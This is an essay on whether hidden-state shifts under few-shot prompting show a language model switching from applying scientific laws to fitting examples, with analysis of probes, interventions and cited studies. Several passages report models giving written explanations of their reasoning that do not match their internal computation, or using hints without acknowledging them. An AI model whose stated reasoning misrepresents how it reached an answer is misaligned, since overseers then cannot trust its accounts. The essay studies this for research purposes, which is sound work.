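# Do activation shifts under few-shot prompting show that a language model has changed strategy?

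## Few-shot prompts, hidden states and what counts as a change of strategy

Few-shot prompting means putting a few solved examples in a language model's prompt before the question. A prompt without examples is a zero-shot prompt. The examples don't change the model's weights (the numbers set by training), but they can change its answers considerably. Researchers call this in-context learning, although they disagree about how much learning takes place.

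Examples also change the numbers that a model computes on the way to its answer. Jang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*, argue that examples push models from recalling a scientific law towards fitting a pattern, and changes in these numbers are part of their evidence. Whether such changes show that a model has started to solve the problem differently depends on what the numbers are and on what counts as solving it differently.

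### From prompt to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The model turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each list is 4,096 numbers long. The list for one token at one layer is a hidden state, and "activations" is the general word for such numbers.

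Most current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer works by addition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the update at layer ℓ roughly as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens, using weightings that the model computes anew for each prompt. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term comes from a small network that processes each token separately. It transforms the information already in the token's hidden state and often adds stored facts. The attention term matters most for few-shot prompting because it is the only way the text of an example can affect the hidden states of the question.

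After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then rescales the scores into probabilities. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes this step in detail. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again. So the last hidden state of a prompt directly determines the probabilities for only the first token of the reply. A model that reasons step by step may write hundreds of tokens before it gives a numerical answer, and each of those tokens has its own hidden states.

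### Why a shift is unsurprising

The activation shift is the difference between a model's hidden states for the same question with and without examples. Since the examples come before the question, and attention draws on all earlier tokens, one would expect a nonzero shift.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved more generally that two different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at the last token of a standard transformer. "Almost surely" means that exceptions exist, but random initialisation followed by ordinary training has zero probability of landing on one. They also searched for exceptions in real models, comparing about 5 billion pairs from 100,000 prompts of encyclopedia text, web text and code, and found none. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of hidden states was 0.62 apart,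 while a pair had to be within one millionth to count as a match.

An extra comma in the prompt is therefore enough to change the activations. A model could ignore the examples, solve the problem exactly as before, and still show a shift. The proof does not establish how large a shift should be, so size might still be informative, but only relative to some baseline, because Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, found that random text of the same length as the examples also moves hidden states.

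### Defining a strategy by what it predicts

A strategy here means a procedure for getting from a question to an answer that can be distinguished from rival procedures by the answers or errors it produces. This definition is narrow. It counts two internal mechanisms as one strategy if they give identical answers to every question, which won't satisfy readers interested in the mechanisms themselves. But it allows claims about strategy to be tested against data and shown to be false.

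Jang and colleagues set their models a task based on Newton's law of cooling. Under this law, an object loses heat at a rate proportional to the difference between its temperature and that of its surroundings, so the difference shrinks exponentially. The model receives some temperature readings and must work out the room temperature and the cooling rate, then predict when the object will reach 30°C.

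In a simpler case, every object starts at 100°C in a room at 20°C. The prompt gives an object's temperature after ten minutes and asks how long after the start it will reach 30°C. In the two solved examples, an object at 40°C after ten minutes takes 15 minutes from the start, and one at 76.6°C takes 60. The question is about an object at 60°C after ten minutes.

A solver that knows the law reasons that the gap to room temperature has fallen from 80 degrees to 40, so it halves every ten minutes. At 30°C the gap is 10 degrees, an eighth of its starting value, which takes three halvings, or 30 minutes. In symbols, the cooling rate is k = ln(80/40)/10 ≈ 0.069 per minute, and the time is ln(80/10)/k = 30 minutes. This is knowledge-driven derivation, which doesn't use the examples.

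Another solver ignores the physics and draws a straight line between the two example answers. At 60°C the line gives

$$15 + \frac{60-40}{76.6-40}\times(60-15) \approx 39.6 \text{ minutes.}$$

This is example-driven fitting. Both examples are consistent with the law, so nothing in the prompt conflicts with what the first solver knows. The two solvers' answers differ by almost ten minutes because the true relation is a curve.

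How much they differ depends on the examples. Suppose the prompt has two more examples, an object at 50°C that takes 21.2 minutes and one at 70°C that takes 44.2 minutes.

| Procedure | Answer with two examples | Answer with four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the law | 30.0 min | 30.0 min |
| Interpolate between the nearest examples | 39.6 min | 32.7 min |
| Fit one least-squares line to all examples | 39.6 min | 36.1 min |

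With four examples, interpolation comes within 10 per cent of the right answer, and a marking scheme with that much tolerance could no longer tell it from the law. The table also shows that "fitting" covers several procedures with different predictions, so a researcher who wants to test for it has to name one. (In one of their analyses, Jang and colleagues chose the least-squares line.)

A single answer of 39.6 would be weak evidence of interpolation, since a solver who knows the law can still make an arithmetic mistake. Errors over many questions are stronger evidence. In this set-up, a solver who interpolates will overshoot whenever the question falls between two examples, because the curve lies below the straight line joining them. There is no obvious reason for arithmetic mistakes to all go in the same direction.

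### Five claims that are easy to run together

Suppose a researcher adds examples to a prompt, sees the hidden states move, and reports that the model has successfully switched strategy. That report can contain up to five separate claims:

1. The activations change.
2. The change comes from what the examples say, rather than from the length or format of the prompt.
3. The changed activations affect the answer.
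4. The answers follow the alternative procedure.
5. That procedure gives correct answers.

Claim 1 is easy to establish, for the reasons above. Claim 2 requires a control prompt that matches the few-shot prompt in length or format but lacks the content under test, as Ovcharov's random text does. Passing that test is not enough to show a change of strategy. For instance, the few-shot prompt might show a model that answers have four decimal places, which could shift its hidden states while it goes on applying the law.

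Claim 3 uses four common research terms. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's hidden states. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the standard account. Information is decodable if a probe or similar tool can read it from those states. The model uses the information if changing it changes the answer in the predicted way. To test this, researchers perform an intervention, in which they edit activations while the model runs, for instance by deleting the information or swapping in its counterpart from another prompt, and observe what happens to the answer.

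A probe can decode information that the model doesn't use. In one condition of the experiments in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer picked out the correct value on 74 per cent of the trials in which the model had just given a wrong one, where chance was about 2 per cent. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found that most of the features a truth probe weighted heavily were not among those the model's answer was most sensitive to. So in the cooling problem, a probe could read "39.6" from the hidden states even though the model answers 30. Interventions can also fail to detect information that the model uses. Barez and colleagues point out that if deleting some information doesn't change the answer, the model may hold a second copy or have another route to the same result.

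Claim 4 can be tested without any of this apparatus. One can put a few hundred cooling questions to a model, with examples chosen so that the law and the line disagree, and check which of the two its answers track. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) ran an equivalent test on small transformers they had trained themselves. In one task, the model sees balls drawn from an urn and has to predict the next. They compared its predictions with those of two ideal predictors, one that assumes the urn is one from training and one that allows for any urn and so relies mainly on the balls drawn so far. They scored the model from 0 (matches one predictor) to 1 (matches the other), which did not require its weights. On the same kind of scale, with the law at 0 and the two-example line at 1, an answer of 38 minutes to the cooling question would score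 0.83.

Evidence of this sort can only compare procedures that somebody thought to write down. It also shows a strategy switch, meaning a change in which procedure produces the answer, only if the model's zero-shot answers followed the law. A model that could not apply the law without examples, and begins to interpolate once it has them, has gained a strategy without giving one up.

### An older distinction: recognising a task and learning one

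An earlier debate about what examples do also relied on outputs alone. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels in few-shot examples with random ones, so a positive film review might be labelled "negative". Performance on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks fell only slightly. The examples seemed to matter mainly for showing what the inputs, the possible labels and the format looked like.

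Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguished task recognition, in which a model uses the examples to identify a familiar task and then relies on its training, from task learning, in which it picks up a new mapping from inputs to labels. When the labels are random, the model can use only task recognition. To isolate task learning, they replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols and removed any hint about the task from the prompt. Across 16 classification datasets, accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as model size and the number of examples increased, while accuracy with arbitrary symbols rose with both. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did about as well with the new labels as with the natural ones.

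These results come from models several generations old, but the vocabulary is still in use. A follow-up, *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025), traced the two abilities to different attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention step) by removing each group in turn. Jang and colleagues equate knowledge-driven derivation with task recognition and example-driven fitting with task learning. The match is loose, because Pan and colleagues treat both abilities as ways of using examples, whereas a model can apply the law of cooling without any. Pan and colleagues also conceded that apparent learning might be a more advanced form of recognition, in which the model maps the pattern in the examples back onto a concept from training. A model that recognized exponential decay in the cooling examples and applied the law would be doing this, and it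 would answer 30.

### What "successfully" can mean

In discussing their hidden-state results, Jang and colleagues caution that the shift does not show "whether the model successfully adopts an alternative strategy". This could mean that the model fully adopts the strategy (claim 4) or that the strategy gives correct answers (claim 5). A model that answers 39.6 to the cooling question, and overshoots just as the line does on all the others, has fully adopted fitting, so claim 4 holds. But its answer is wrong by nearly ten minutes, so claim 5 fails. If the same model is given four examples and interpolates between the nearest two, a marker who allows a 10 per cent error will pass it, and will give the same score to a model that applied the law.

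## Answers and accuracy when examples are added

Jang and colleagues argue that GPT-5.2, a large OpenAI model, changed strategy in their main experiment while its overall accuracy barely changed. Adding ten examples lowered its average accuracy across 60 tasks from 73 to 72 per cent. However, accuracy fell by almost 16 percentage points in economics and rose by 13 in geoscience.

### Sixty tasks in five sciences

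The tasks cover biology, chemistry, economics, geoscience and physics, with twelve from each. Like the cooling problem, each task requires the model to infer one or more hidden quantities from observations and then apply a textbook law. Jang and colleagues generated 50 problems per task, each with its own numbers, and tested GPT-5.2 on them, both with no examples and with ten. The same law generated the examples, so they agree with the correct formula. Each example pairs observations with an answer and shows no working.

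Both prompts instruct the model to show its reasoning. The zero-shot prompt ends by asking it to solve the problem step by step, but the few-shot prompt ends with the word "Answer" and an equals sign, which somewhat encourages the model to respond with a number.

A second model, GPT-4o, then classified the written solutions as knowledge-driven, fitting, or hybrid. Hybrid solutions use a formula but take some of its coefficients from the examples. This classification assumes that the written reasoning reflects what the model being tested actually did, which it may not.

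| Domain | Accuracy, no examples | Accuracy, ten examples | Knowledge-driven, no examples | Knowledge-driven, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 88.3% | 72.7% | 100.0% | 80.3% |
| Chemistry | 66.0% | 59.8% | 91.8% | 81.3% |
| Physics | 85.0% | 85.2% | 99.8% | 93.8% |
| Biology | 71.2% | 72.5% | 87.8% | 74.7% |
| Geoscience | 55.3% | 68.7% | 85.7% | 65.7% |

The knowledge-driven share fell in every domain, by 6 points in physics and by about 20 in economics and geoscience. Jang and colleagues say of the model's knowledge recall that "it abandons it everywhere". That is too strong. Even with ten examples in the prompt, 79 per cent of all answers were still knowledge-driven, down from 93 per cent. The class lost 416 answers on balance, and most of the difference turned up among the hybrids, which grew by 302, while pure fitting grew by only 114. (Pure fitting also had 189 answers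 in the zero-shot condition, where there were no examples to fit, so the class is broader than example-driven fitting.)

One of their hybrid cases illustrates a partial change. The task is to find the consumer surplus (roughly, what buyers gain by paying less than they were willing to) in a market with two competing firms. With examples, GPT-5.2 correctly derived the quantity sold, 66.7, from the law. It then interpolated between the surpluses of two examples with quantities of 60 and 70, which gave 1,544.8 instead of the correct 1,481.5. The interpolation ignored the slope of the demand curve, which also affects the surplus.

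The accuracy results for economics and geoscience replicated in other models. Jang and colleagues ran 30 problems per task on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3. In all three, economics accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points and geoscience accuracy rose by 10 to 18 points.

They depend more on the choice of tasks. In economics, one task (finding the income needed to reach a given level of utility) fell from 76 per cent to 14. In geoscience, a task about sediment settling in water rose from 26 per cent to 100. When Jang and colleagues dropped the two most extreme tasks from each domain, the economics loss shrank to 9.2 points and the geoscience gain to 4.6. GPT-5.2 scored low on the cooling problem both without examples (26 per cent) and with them (18 per cent).

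### Which answers account for the change

If examples lower accuracy by making the model switch to a worse procedure, the losses should come from the answers that changed class. Jang and colleagues published the accuracy and number of answers for each class, which is enough for a rough check. The split below is this report's own calculation.

Economics is the simpler case because every zero-shot answer was knowledge-driven, so any answer in another class must have changed. With ten examples, 482 of the 600 answers stayed knowledge-driven, and about 78 per cent of them were right, compared with 88.3 per cent of the zero-shot answers. The other 118 were right about half the time. Accuracy fell by ten points on 80 per cent of the answers, which lowered overall accuracy by about 8 points, and by 38 points on the remaining 20 per cent, which lowered it by about 7.5. Roughly half of the 15.7-point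 drop therefore came from answers that the researchers classified as still deriving the result from the law. A change of strategy can't explain that half, unless the classification missed it.

In geoscience all three classes had some zero-shot answers, which allows a different method: hold the zero-shot accuracy of each class fixed and change only the mix. Without examples, knowledge-driven answers were right 54.1 per cent of the time, fitting answers 64.6 per cent, and hybrids 3 times out of 7. Applying those rates to the ten-example mix of 394, 114 and 92 answers gives

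$$\frac{394\times 0.541+114\times 0.646+92\times 0.429}{600}\approx 54.4\%$$

Accuracy rose from 55.3 per cent zero-shot to 68.7 per cent with examples. The change in the mix of strategies contributed about −1 percentage point, and changes within strategy classes contributed about +14.

The hybrid rate rests on only seven answers, and the figures change with how the answers are classified. Merging hybrids with knowledge-driven answers, since both invoke a formula, changes the mix's contribution to +0.6. Jang and colleagues also sorted the answers by whether the law was correct and whether the numbers were, and on that sorting the mix accounts for between 5 and 6 of 15 points. Most of the gain falls within classes on all three versions, but the exact split is unreliable. The tasks in each class also differ between conditions. If the examples lead the model to fit mainly on hard tasks, the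 difficulty of those tasks, rather than fitting itself, will make the fitting class look inaccurate.

In geoscience, the gain came from answers that used a formula. The joint accuracy of the two classes that use one rose from 54 to 72 per cent, while the accuracy of pure fitting fell from 65 to 54 per cent. The settling task suggests why. The model is given the time a particle takes to fall through some depth of water and must find the new time after a "depth shift". In the zero-shot solution that Jang and colleagues reproduce, GPT-5.2 applied the right law but subtracted the shift from the depth, when it was meant to be added, and answered 66.61. With examples, the model added the shift and got the correct answer, 197.73.

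Jang and colleagues present this second solution as pattern-fitting without physics. But the formula that the model used was

$$t_{\text{new}} = t \times \frac{H+\text{shift}}{H}$$

where H is the original depth and t the original time. This is what the law implies. At constant speed v = H/t, falling through H + shift takes (H + shift)/v, which is the same expression. Under a definition that separates strategies by the answers they produce, the model did not change strategy here. It learned from the examples which way the shift goes, something the wording of the problem had left open. Jang and colleagues do acknowledge that examples supplied conventions in geoscience, though they count the result as displaced knowledge all the same.

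### Pseudonyms, worked solutions and warnings

Jang and colleagues ran several variations on GPT-5.2 to find out why examples have this effect and whether a better prompt prevents it. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Condition | Economics | Chemistry | Physics | Biology | Geoscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 88.3 | 66.0 | 85.0 | 71.2 | 55.3 |
| Ten examples | 72.7 | 59.8 | 85.2 | 72.5 | 68.7 |
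| Pseudonyms, no examples | 2.5 | 13.8 | 10.2 | 8.3 | 3.5 |
| Pseudonyms, ten examples | 40.0 | 25.8 | 26.2 | 21.7 | 32.2 |
| Ten worked solutions to other tasks | 77.5 | 62.2 | 85.6 | 69.2 | 66.9 |
| Model states the formula, then sees examples | 75.4 | 63.3 | 85.0 | 68.8 | 70.0 |
| Prompt names the law | 67.9 | 51.7 | 77.5 | 48.3 | 77.9 |
| Prompt warns against fitting | 69.2 | 49.6 | 80.8 | 48.8 | 76.3 |
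| Model checks its answer against the law | 62.9 | 52.9 | 72.5 | 46.3 | 70.4 |

The pseudonym test replaced the scientific vocabulary with invented terms but kept the mathematics the same, and zero-shot accuracy collapsed. Jang and colleagues conclude that the model recalls a law by recognising keywords rather than by analysing the problem. They may be right, but the test also removes information needed to identify the law. If a problem no longer states that a number is the temperature of a cooling object, for example, a physicist would probably fail too.

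It is more useful to compare the two rows with ten examples. The examples contain the same kind of numerical pattern in both, but accuracy is 33 to 59 points higher with the real vocabulary. If GPT-5.2 had largely switched from using its scientific knowledge to fitting the pattern, hiding the vocabulary should have lowered accuracy much less.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, found something similar with measured data. They gave GPT-5.2 and four other large models rows from 20 scientific datasets, with or without variable names, and asked them to predict a single number. They scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Including the names raised the median R² by 0.34 with five examples in the prompt, but by only 0.04 with 100.

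They suggest that the suppression Jang and colleagues report is consistent with Bayesian updating, in which a model's knowledge is a prior whose influence declines as examples accumulate. Their best evidence comes from tasks in which the examples contradict the names. On a scale from +1 (predictions follow the names) to −1 (predictions follow the contradicting examples), the median across the five models fell from 0.89 with no contradicting examples to −0.24 with five. With the names hidden, it fell from 0 to −0.86, so the names still influenced predictions even when every example contradicted them. This looks more like weighing prior knowledge against the examples than switching from one to the other. Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024) had already argued this in *Learning vs Retrieval*, based on experiments with older models.

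The Bayesian account explains only part of what Jang and colleagues saw, because their examples don't contradict the law. Someone who already believes the law and sees ten cases that obey it should believe it more firmly and keep answering according to it. The account fits the geoscience results, where the examples settled what the question meant, but not the economics results, where a model that already got 88 per cent right moved away from the correct answers.

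The worked solutions also raise a problem for the fitting account. Bare examples might lower accuracy because they contain no reasoning, so Jang and colleagues tried examples with full derivations. When the derivations were for the same task as the question, accuracy was above 98 per cent everywhere, but the model could copy the procedure, so they then took the ten derivations from other tasks in the same science. Economics accuracy was 77.5 per cent, still almost 11 points below zero-shot, and they conclude that "displacement persists".

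The ten derivations concern other tasks, so they contain no input-output pairs for the model to fit for the question at hand. If accuracy still falls by two-thirds as much as it did with bare examples, most of the economics loss may have a cause other than fitting the examples. The model may be applying a formula from a related task, or the extra material may just be distracting. *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024) offers some support for the second explanation, since it found that adding text to a prompt suppressed models' use of their own knowledge even when the text was irrelevant to the question.

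The results of the four attempts at prevention are also not what we would expect if the model were forgetting to use the law. Naming the correct law in the prompt lowered biology accuracy from 72.5 per cent to 48.3. Telling the model not to fit patterns, or to check its answer against the governing formula, had about the same effect. The best geoscience result, 77.9 per cent, came from naming the law and giving examples together, which makes sense if the examples contribute conventions and the model contributes the physics. These runs used only 20 problems per task, so differences of a few points mean little, but the 24-point drop in biology is large.

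### What models can learn from examples alone

The fitting account also assumes that the model can get something useful from the examples. Jang and colleagues tested this with six invented functions and no scientific setting, using 0, 5, 10 or 20 examples. For the one function whose target was directly observable in the inputs, accuracy reached 100 per cent with five examples. The other five required the model to work out hidden quantities and combine them, for instance as a sum, a ratio or an exponential. Accuracy on these levelled off near 15 per cent, with individual results at 20 examples ranging from 2 to 30 per cent.

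This is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the main experiment. Of the geoscience answers that GPT-4o classified as fitting, 54 per cent were right. If GPT-5.2 can infer such functions from numbers alone only about 15 per cent of the time, then either the geoscience functions are much easier or many of the "fitting" answers relied on subject knowledge, as the settling solution did.

A model whose accuracy levels off at 15 per cent may still be learning from the examples, since a near miss counts as wrong. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, measured the size of the error instead. They drew random functions of one to four variables, gave open models up to 49 noisy examples, and compared the models' errors with those of Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that they had set up for the kind of function being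 drawn. With enough examples, the errors of Qwen-3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters came close to those of the regression. They were also well below the expected error of copying the nearest example, but copying is a weak baseline here. The noise was as large as the variation in the functions, so always guessing the average would do at least as well.

Adding more examples may help even when a few make answers worse. Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs*, asked nine models from the GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families to predict three properties of molecules. In 19 of the 27 combinations of model and property, predictions correlated less well with the true values with 60 examples than with none. In 21 of the 27, predictions were better with 1,000 examples than with 60. The researchers suggest that a small set of examples conflicts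 with the model's existing knowledge but is not enough to replace it.

The results could have a simpler explanation, because the prompts gave different instructions. The zero-shot prompt asked for a value without reasoning, while the prompts with examples told the model to find similar molecules, rank them and take a weighted average of their values. The model may therefore have fitted its answers to the examples because it was told to, and a weighted average will naturally be more accurate when there are 1,000 molecules to choose from.

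### The probability of each procedure's answer

Jang and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on classifying written solutions. It used three small open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. For each of 300 problems they computed two numbers, the answer that a least-squares linear fit to the ten examples would give and the correct answer under the law. They then measured how much adding the examples changed the log probability that the model assigned to each number:

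$$\Delta \ell(y)=\log P(y\mid \text{question, ten examples})-\log P(y\mid \text{question alone})$$

| Model | Change for the linear fit's answer | Change for the law's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.37 | −1.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.82 | −1.39 |
| Mistral-7B | +2.77 | −0.89 |

If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the linear fit's answer became about 4 to 17 times as probable, and the probability of the law's answer fell to between a fifth and two-fifths of what it had been. The linear fit's answer became more probable on 77 to 89 per cent of the problems, depending on the model.

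Of Jang and colleagues' evidence from inside or near the inside of a model, this comes closest to establishing claim 4, that the answers follow the alternative procedure. They name a rival procedure, work out what it would answer, and check whether the model moves towards that answer on the same question. The distance between hidden states can't show this, because the states can move a long way without favouring either answer. The fall in the second column also matters, because if examples that end in numbers had just made any number more probable as a reply, the law's answer should have gained too.

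Still, a change in log probability doesn't show how probable the answer was to begin with. An answer that goes from one chance in 10,000 to one in 600 has gained about 2.8 in log probability, but the model will still almost never give it. It is unclear whether models this small would produce either answer. Nafar and colleagues left Mistral 7B out of their study because it was too poor at regression. The test also scores a number as a direct reply to the prompt, whereas GPT-5.2 in the main experiment wrote out its reasoning first. A model with 7 billion parameters may have had little chance of applying the law in a single step even without examples, in which case adding them could not have stopped it from deriving the answer from knowledge. The second column shows only that the correct answer became less probable.

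The first column also doesn't show that the models compute a linear fit. The tasks most often have six observed quantities, so the fit estimates seven coefficients from ten examples, and its answers can be erratic. On the real datasets that Ma and colleagues used, least squares with ten examples had a median R² of −0.54, far worse than guessing the average. GPT-5.2 reached 0.58 on the same examples with the variable names included, so it wasn't computing a least-squares fit there. Akata and colleagues found that model predictions were generally more probable under rough, locally varying functions than under smooth ones, though part of this was an artefact of their method. That would be more consistent with interpolating between nearby examples than with fitting a single line. Interpolation and line fitting gave different answers to the cooling problem once there were four examples. Scoring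 the answers from several such procedures, not only least squares, would show which gains the most.

The format of the answers could also matter. The log probability of a number is a sum over its tokens, so if the two target numbers differ in length or in how they are written, the examples could favour one of them for that reason alone. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that, in tests of recent open models on mathematics problems, worked examples mainly aligned the output format and did not improve the reasoning. A simple control would be to shuffle the answers among the ten examples, which would keep the format and range of the numbers but remove the relation between observations and answers. If the answer from the original, unshuffled fit gained just as much probability, the models would not be responding to that relation.

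## Written reasoning as evidence of the strategy used

In their main experiment, Jang and colleagues estimated how often a language model used each strategy by having GPT-4o label the model's written solutions. GPT-4o labelled a solution "knowledge-driven" if it referred to named equations and derived the parameters algebraically, "fitting" if it extrapolated numerically from the examples, and "hybrid" if it mixed the two.

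### How reliable the labels are

To check the labels, two people independently classified 100 of the 6,000 solutions. The sample included 20 solutions from each science, and half of the 100 were written without examples. The two people agreed on 98, and GPT-4o's labels matched their consensus on 96.

That result is less impressive than it sounds. GPT-4o labelled about 86 per cent of the solutions knowledge-driven, so if the sample was typical, a classifier that gave every solution that label would have scored about 86 per cent. The sample would also have contained only about six hybrids. The two people disagreed twice, both times about whether a solution was hybrid or knowledge-driven. Jang and colleagues give these disagreements little weight because neither concerned the line between knowledge-driven and fitting, which they say drives their main results. But most of the reported shift was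 into the hybrid class.

In the worst case, GPT-4o's four errors would all be few-shot solutions it wrongly excluded from the knowledge-driven class. With 50 few-shot solutions, that would explain 8 points of the overall 14-point fall and still leave a fall of 6 points.

The wording of a classifier's prompt can matter much more. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered one step of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. When it still got the right answer, a second model judged whether the first had openly corrected the mistake or silently ignored it. Across four versions of the judge's prompt, the share judged silent ranged from 4 to 89 per cent. GPT-4o's labels matched the human labels well, which suggests that the distinction between deriving and fitting is fairly reliable, but a different prompt could easily change the number of hybrids.

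The label also depends on how the model presents its solution. In the settling problem, GPT-5.2 presented its formula as a relationship inferred from the examples. If it had presented the same formula as a consequence of constant velocity, the solution would probably have counted as knowledge-driven.

All of these checks concern the text, so two people and GPT-4o could agree on every solution and still be wrong about how the model reached its answers. Jang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

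### An explanation that didn't match the calculation

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. They built an approximation of the model from more interpretable parts, followed which parts influenced which, and tested the resulting hypotheses by intervening in the original model. They found two parallel paths. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other looked up the sum's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

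An annotator would label that reply as schoolbook addition. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but develops its own internal methods for doing it. The same could be true of textbook science problems, since their written solutions start from the law.

This example is limited evidence about GPT-5.2. Claude gave its explanation after a one-word answer, so the explanation can't have contributed to the answer, whereas GPT-5.2 wrote its working first. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. And written explanations sometimes do match the model's internal computation. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 in writing, Anthropic found the intermediate step, the square root of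 64, inside the model, but when Claude claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, Anthropic found no sign of any calculation.

### How often text and internal evidence disagree

Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, measured this more systematically in three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. For each task they picked one strategy, then recorded whether the model's text showed it and whether internal evidence did. The table gives the share of cases in which the text and the internal evidence disagreed.

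| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step factual questions | 49.5% | 43.0% | 54.3% |
| Questions with a misleading hint | 31.6% | 19.1% | 31.9% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 34.1% | 31.5% | 21.8% |

In the multiplication prompt, Hong and colleagues told the model to write out long multiplication. For 62 × 79, this means writing the partial products 558 and 4,340, then their sum, 4,898. They changed one partial product by up to 9 and checked whether the sum changed to match. If it did, the model was adding the written partial products. If it didn't, they concluded that the model had recalled the answer directly, although it might instead have detected and corrected the error. They used these results to train a probe that predicts whether a model is adding the partial products or recalling the answer. On 24 per cent of problems, Qwen3-8B wrote working that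 added up but apparently didn't use it.

The factual questions show the most disagreement, but the evidence there is weaker. In one question, the model is asked for the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse and told to name the spouse first. The researchers use a probe to look for "Justin Bieber" in the hidden states at the last token of "Hailey Bieber". In most of the disagreements, the model wrote the name of an intermediate person or thing that the probe couldn't find. The model's hidden states must have contained enough information to produce that name, so the probe's failure shows only that the name wasn't readable where the researchers looked.

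The hint task is the closest to few-shot prompting, because extra material in the prompt influences the answer. Hong and colleagues added a sentence suggesting a wrong option, and trained a probe to detect when this hint had swayed the model. The model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning in only 23 to 29 per cent of those cases, even though the judge counted indirect signs as acknowledgement. If GPT-5.2 used its examples without mentioning them, GPT-4o would have labelled those solutions knowledge-driven, and the true shift would be larger than the reported one. The settling problem shows that errors in the opposite direction are also possible.

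Hong and colleagues then trained the models to make their text agree with the internal evidence. Agreement improved significantly in 25 of 27 combinations of model, task and training method. On the factual questions and the hints, it improved mostly because the models changed what they wrote. Interventions on the relevant information changed the output about as often after training as before (61 and 65 per cent for the factual questions, 60 and 63 for the hints). In multiplication, agreement improved because the computation changed. Altering a partial product affected the output 29 per cent of the time before training and 72 per cent after. These figures cover only the cases in which training had brought text and internal evidence closer together, which accounts for some of the rise. The change over the whole test set was smaller.

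Training can therefore change a model's account of its reasoning without changing the reasoning much. Examples in a prompt might do the same. GPT-5.2 could apply the law in both conditions, and its written reasoning could mention examples more often only because the prompt contains them.

### Looking for the carry

Column addition is a good test case because its intermediate steps are known exactly. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with released versions from successive stages of training. When the model is prompted to reason step by step, its written reasoning typically goes column by column and mentions the carries. Dalton looked for those carries in the hidden states of the final version and the version from after the first stage of instruction training.

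At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, probes predicted whether a column would receive a carry with 71 per cent accuracy in the early version and 74 per cent in the final one. Always guessing the more common case would score 57 per cent. Two-thirds of the way through the written working, the probes' accuracy was only 57 and 61 per cent, possibly because a model has less need to track a carry internally once it has written the carry down.

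Dalton then tried to control the carry. In 1,347 + 2,225 = 3,572, the ones digits add up to 12, so a 1 carries into the tens. Without that carry, the tens digit would be 6 instead of 7, and the answer would be 3,562. An intervention that removes the carry should therefore change only the tens digit.

Pushing the hidden states in the direction the probe had found worked no better than pushing them in random directions. A more complex method learned which part of the hidden state to swap between two problems with opposite carries. On 64 new pairs, it produced the predicted full answer once in the early version (1.6 per cent) and eight times in the final version (12.5 per cent). Copying the hidden states of eight tokens directly from one problem to the other never produced that answer.

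Zero successes in 64 attempts is good evidence that this particular intervention works less than about 5 per cent of the time, but the model may still carry. Information about the carry might be spread over more tokens or layers than the intervention touched, so later steps could recover the original carry from somewhere else, including the text already written. The information might also take a form that the swap doesn't capture, or the learning procedure might have made a poor choice of what to swap.

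The model might also add without an explicit carry, as Claude's two paths for 36 + 59 do, so a search for one could fail even though the model adds correctly. Dalton's results can't distinguish this from a carry that the methods missed. A successful carry swap would have been much more informative, because it is hard to see why the swap would change exactly the right digit if the model weren't using the carry.

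### When the written steps do the work

Some researchers argue that the text is part of the computation. A model takes every token it writes as input, so later steps can use an intermediate result it has written. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) mentions a proposal to treat written reasoning as "externalized computational state", along with findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer.

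This argument has some force for the science tasks. To solve the full cooling problem, a model must find two unknown quantities and then a time. If it can't do all of that in one step, it has to work from something it has written.

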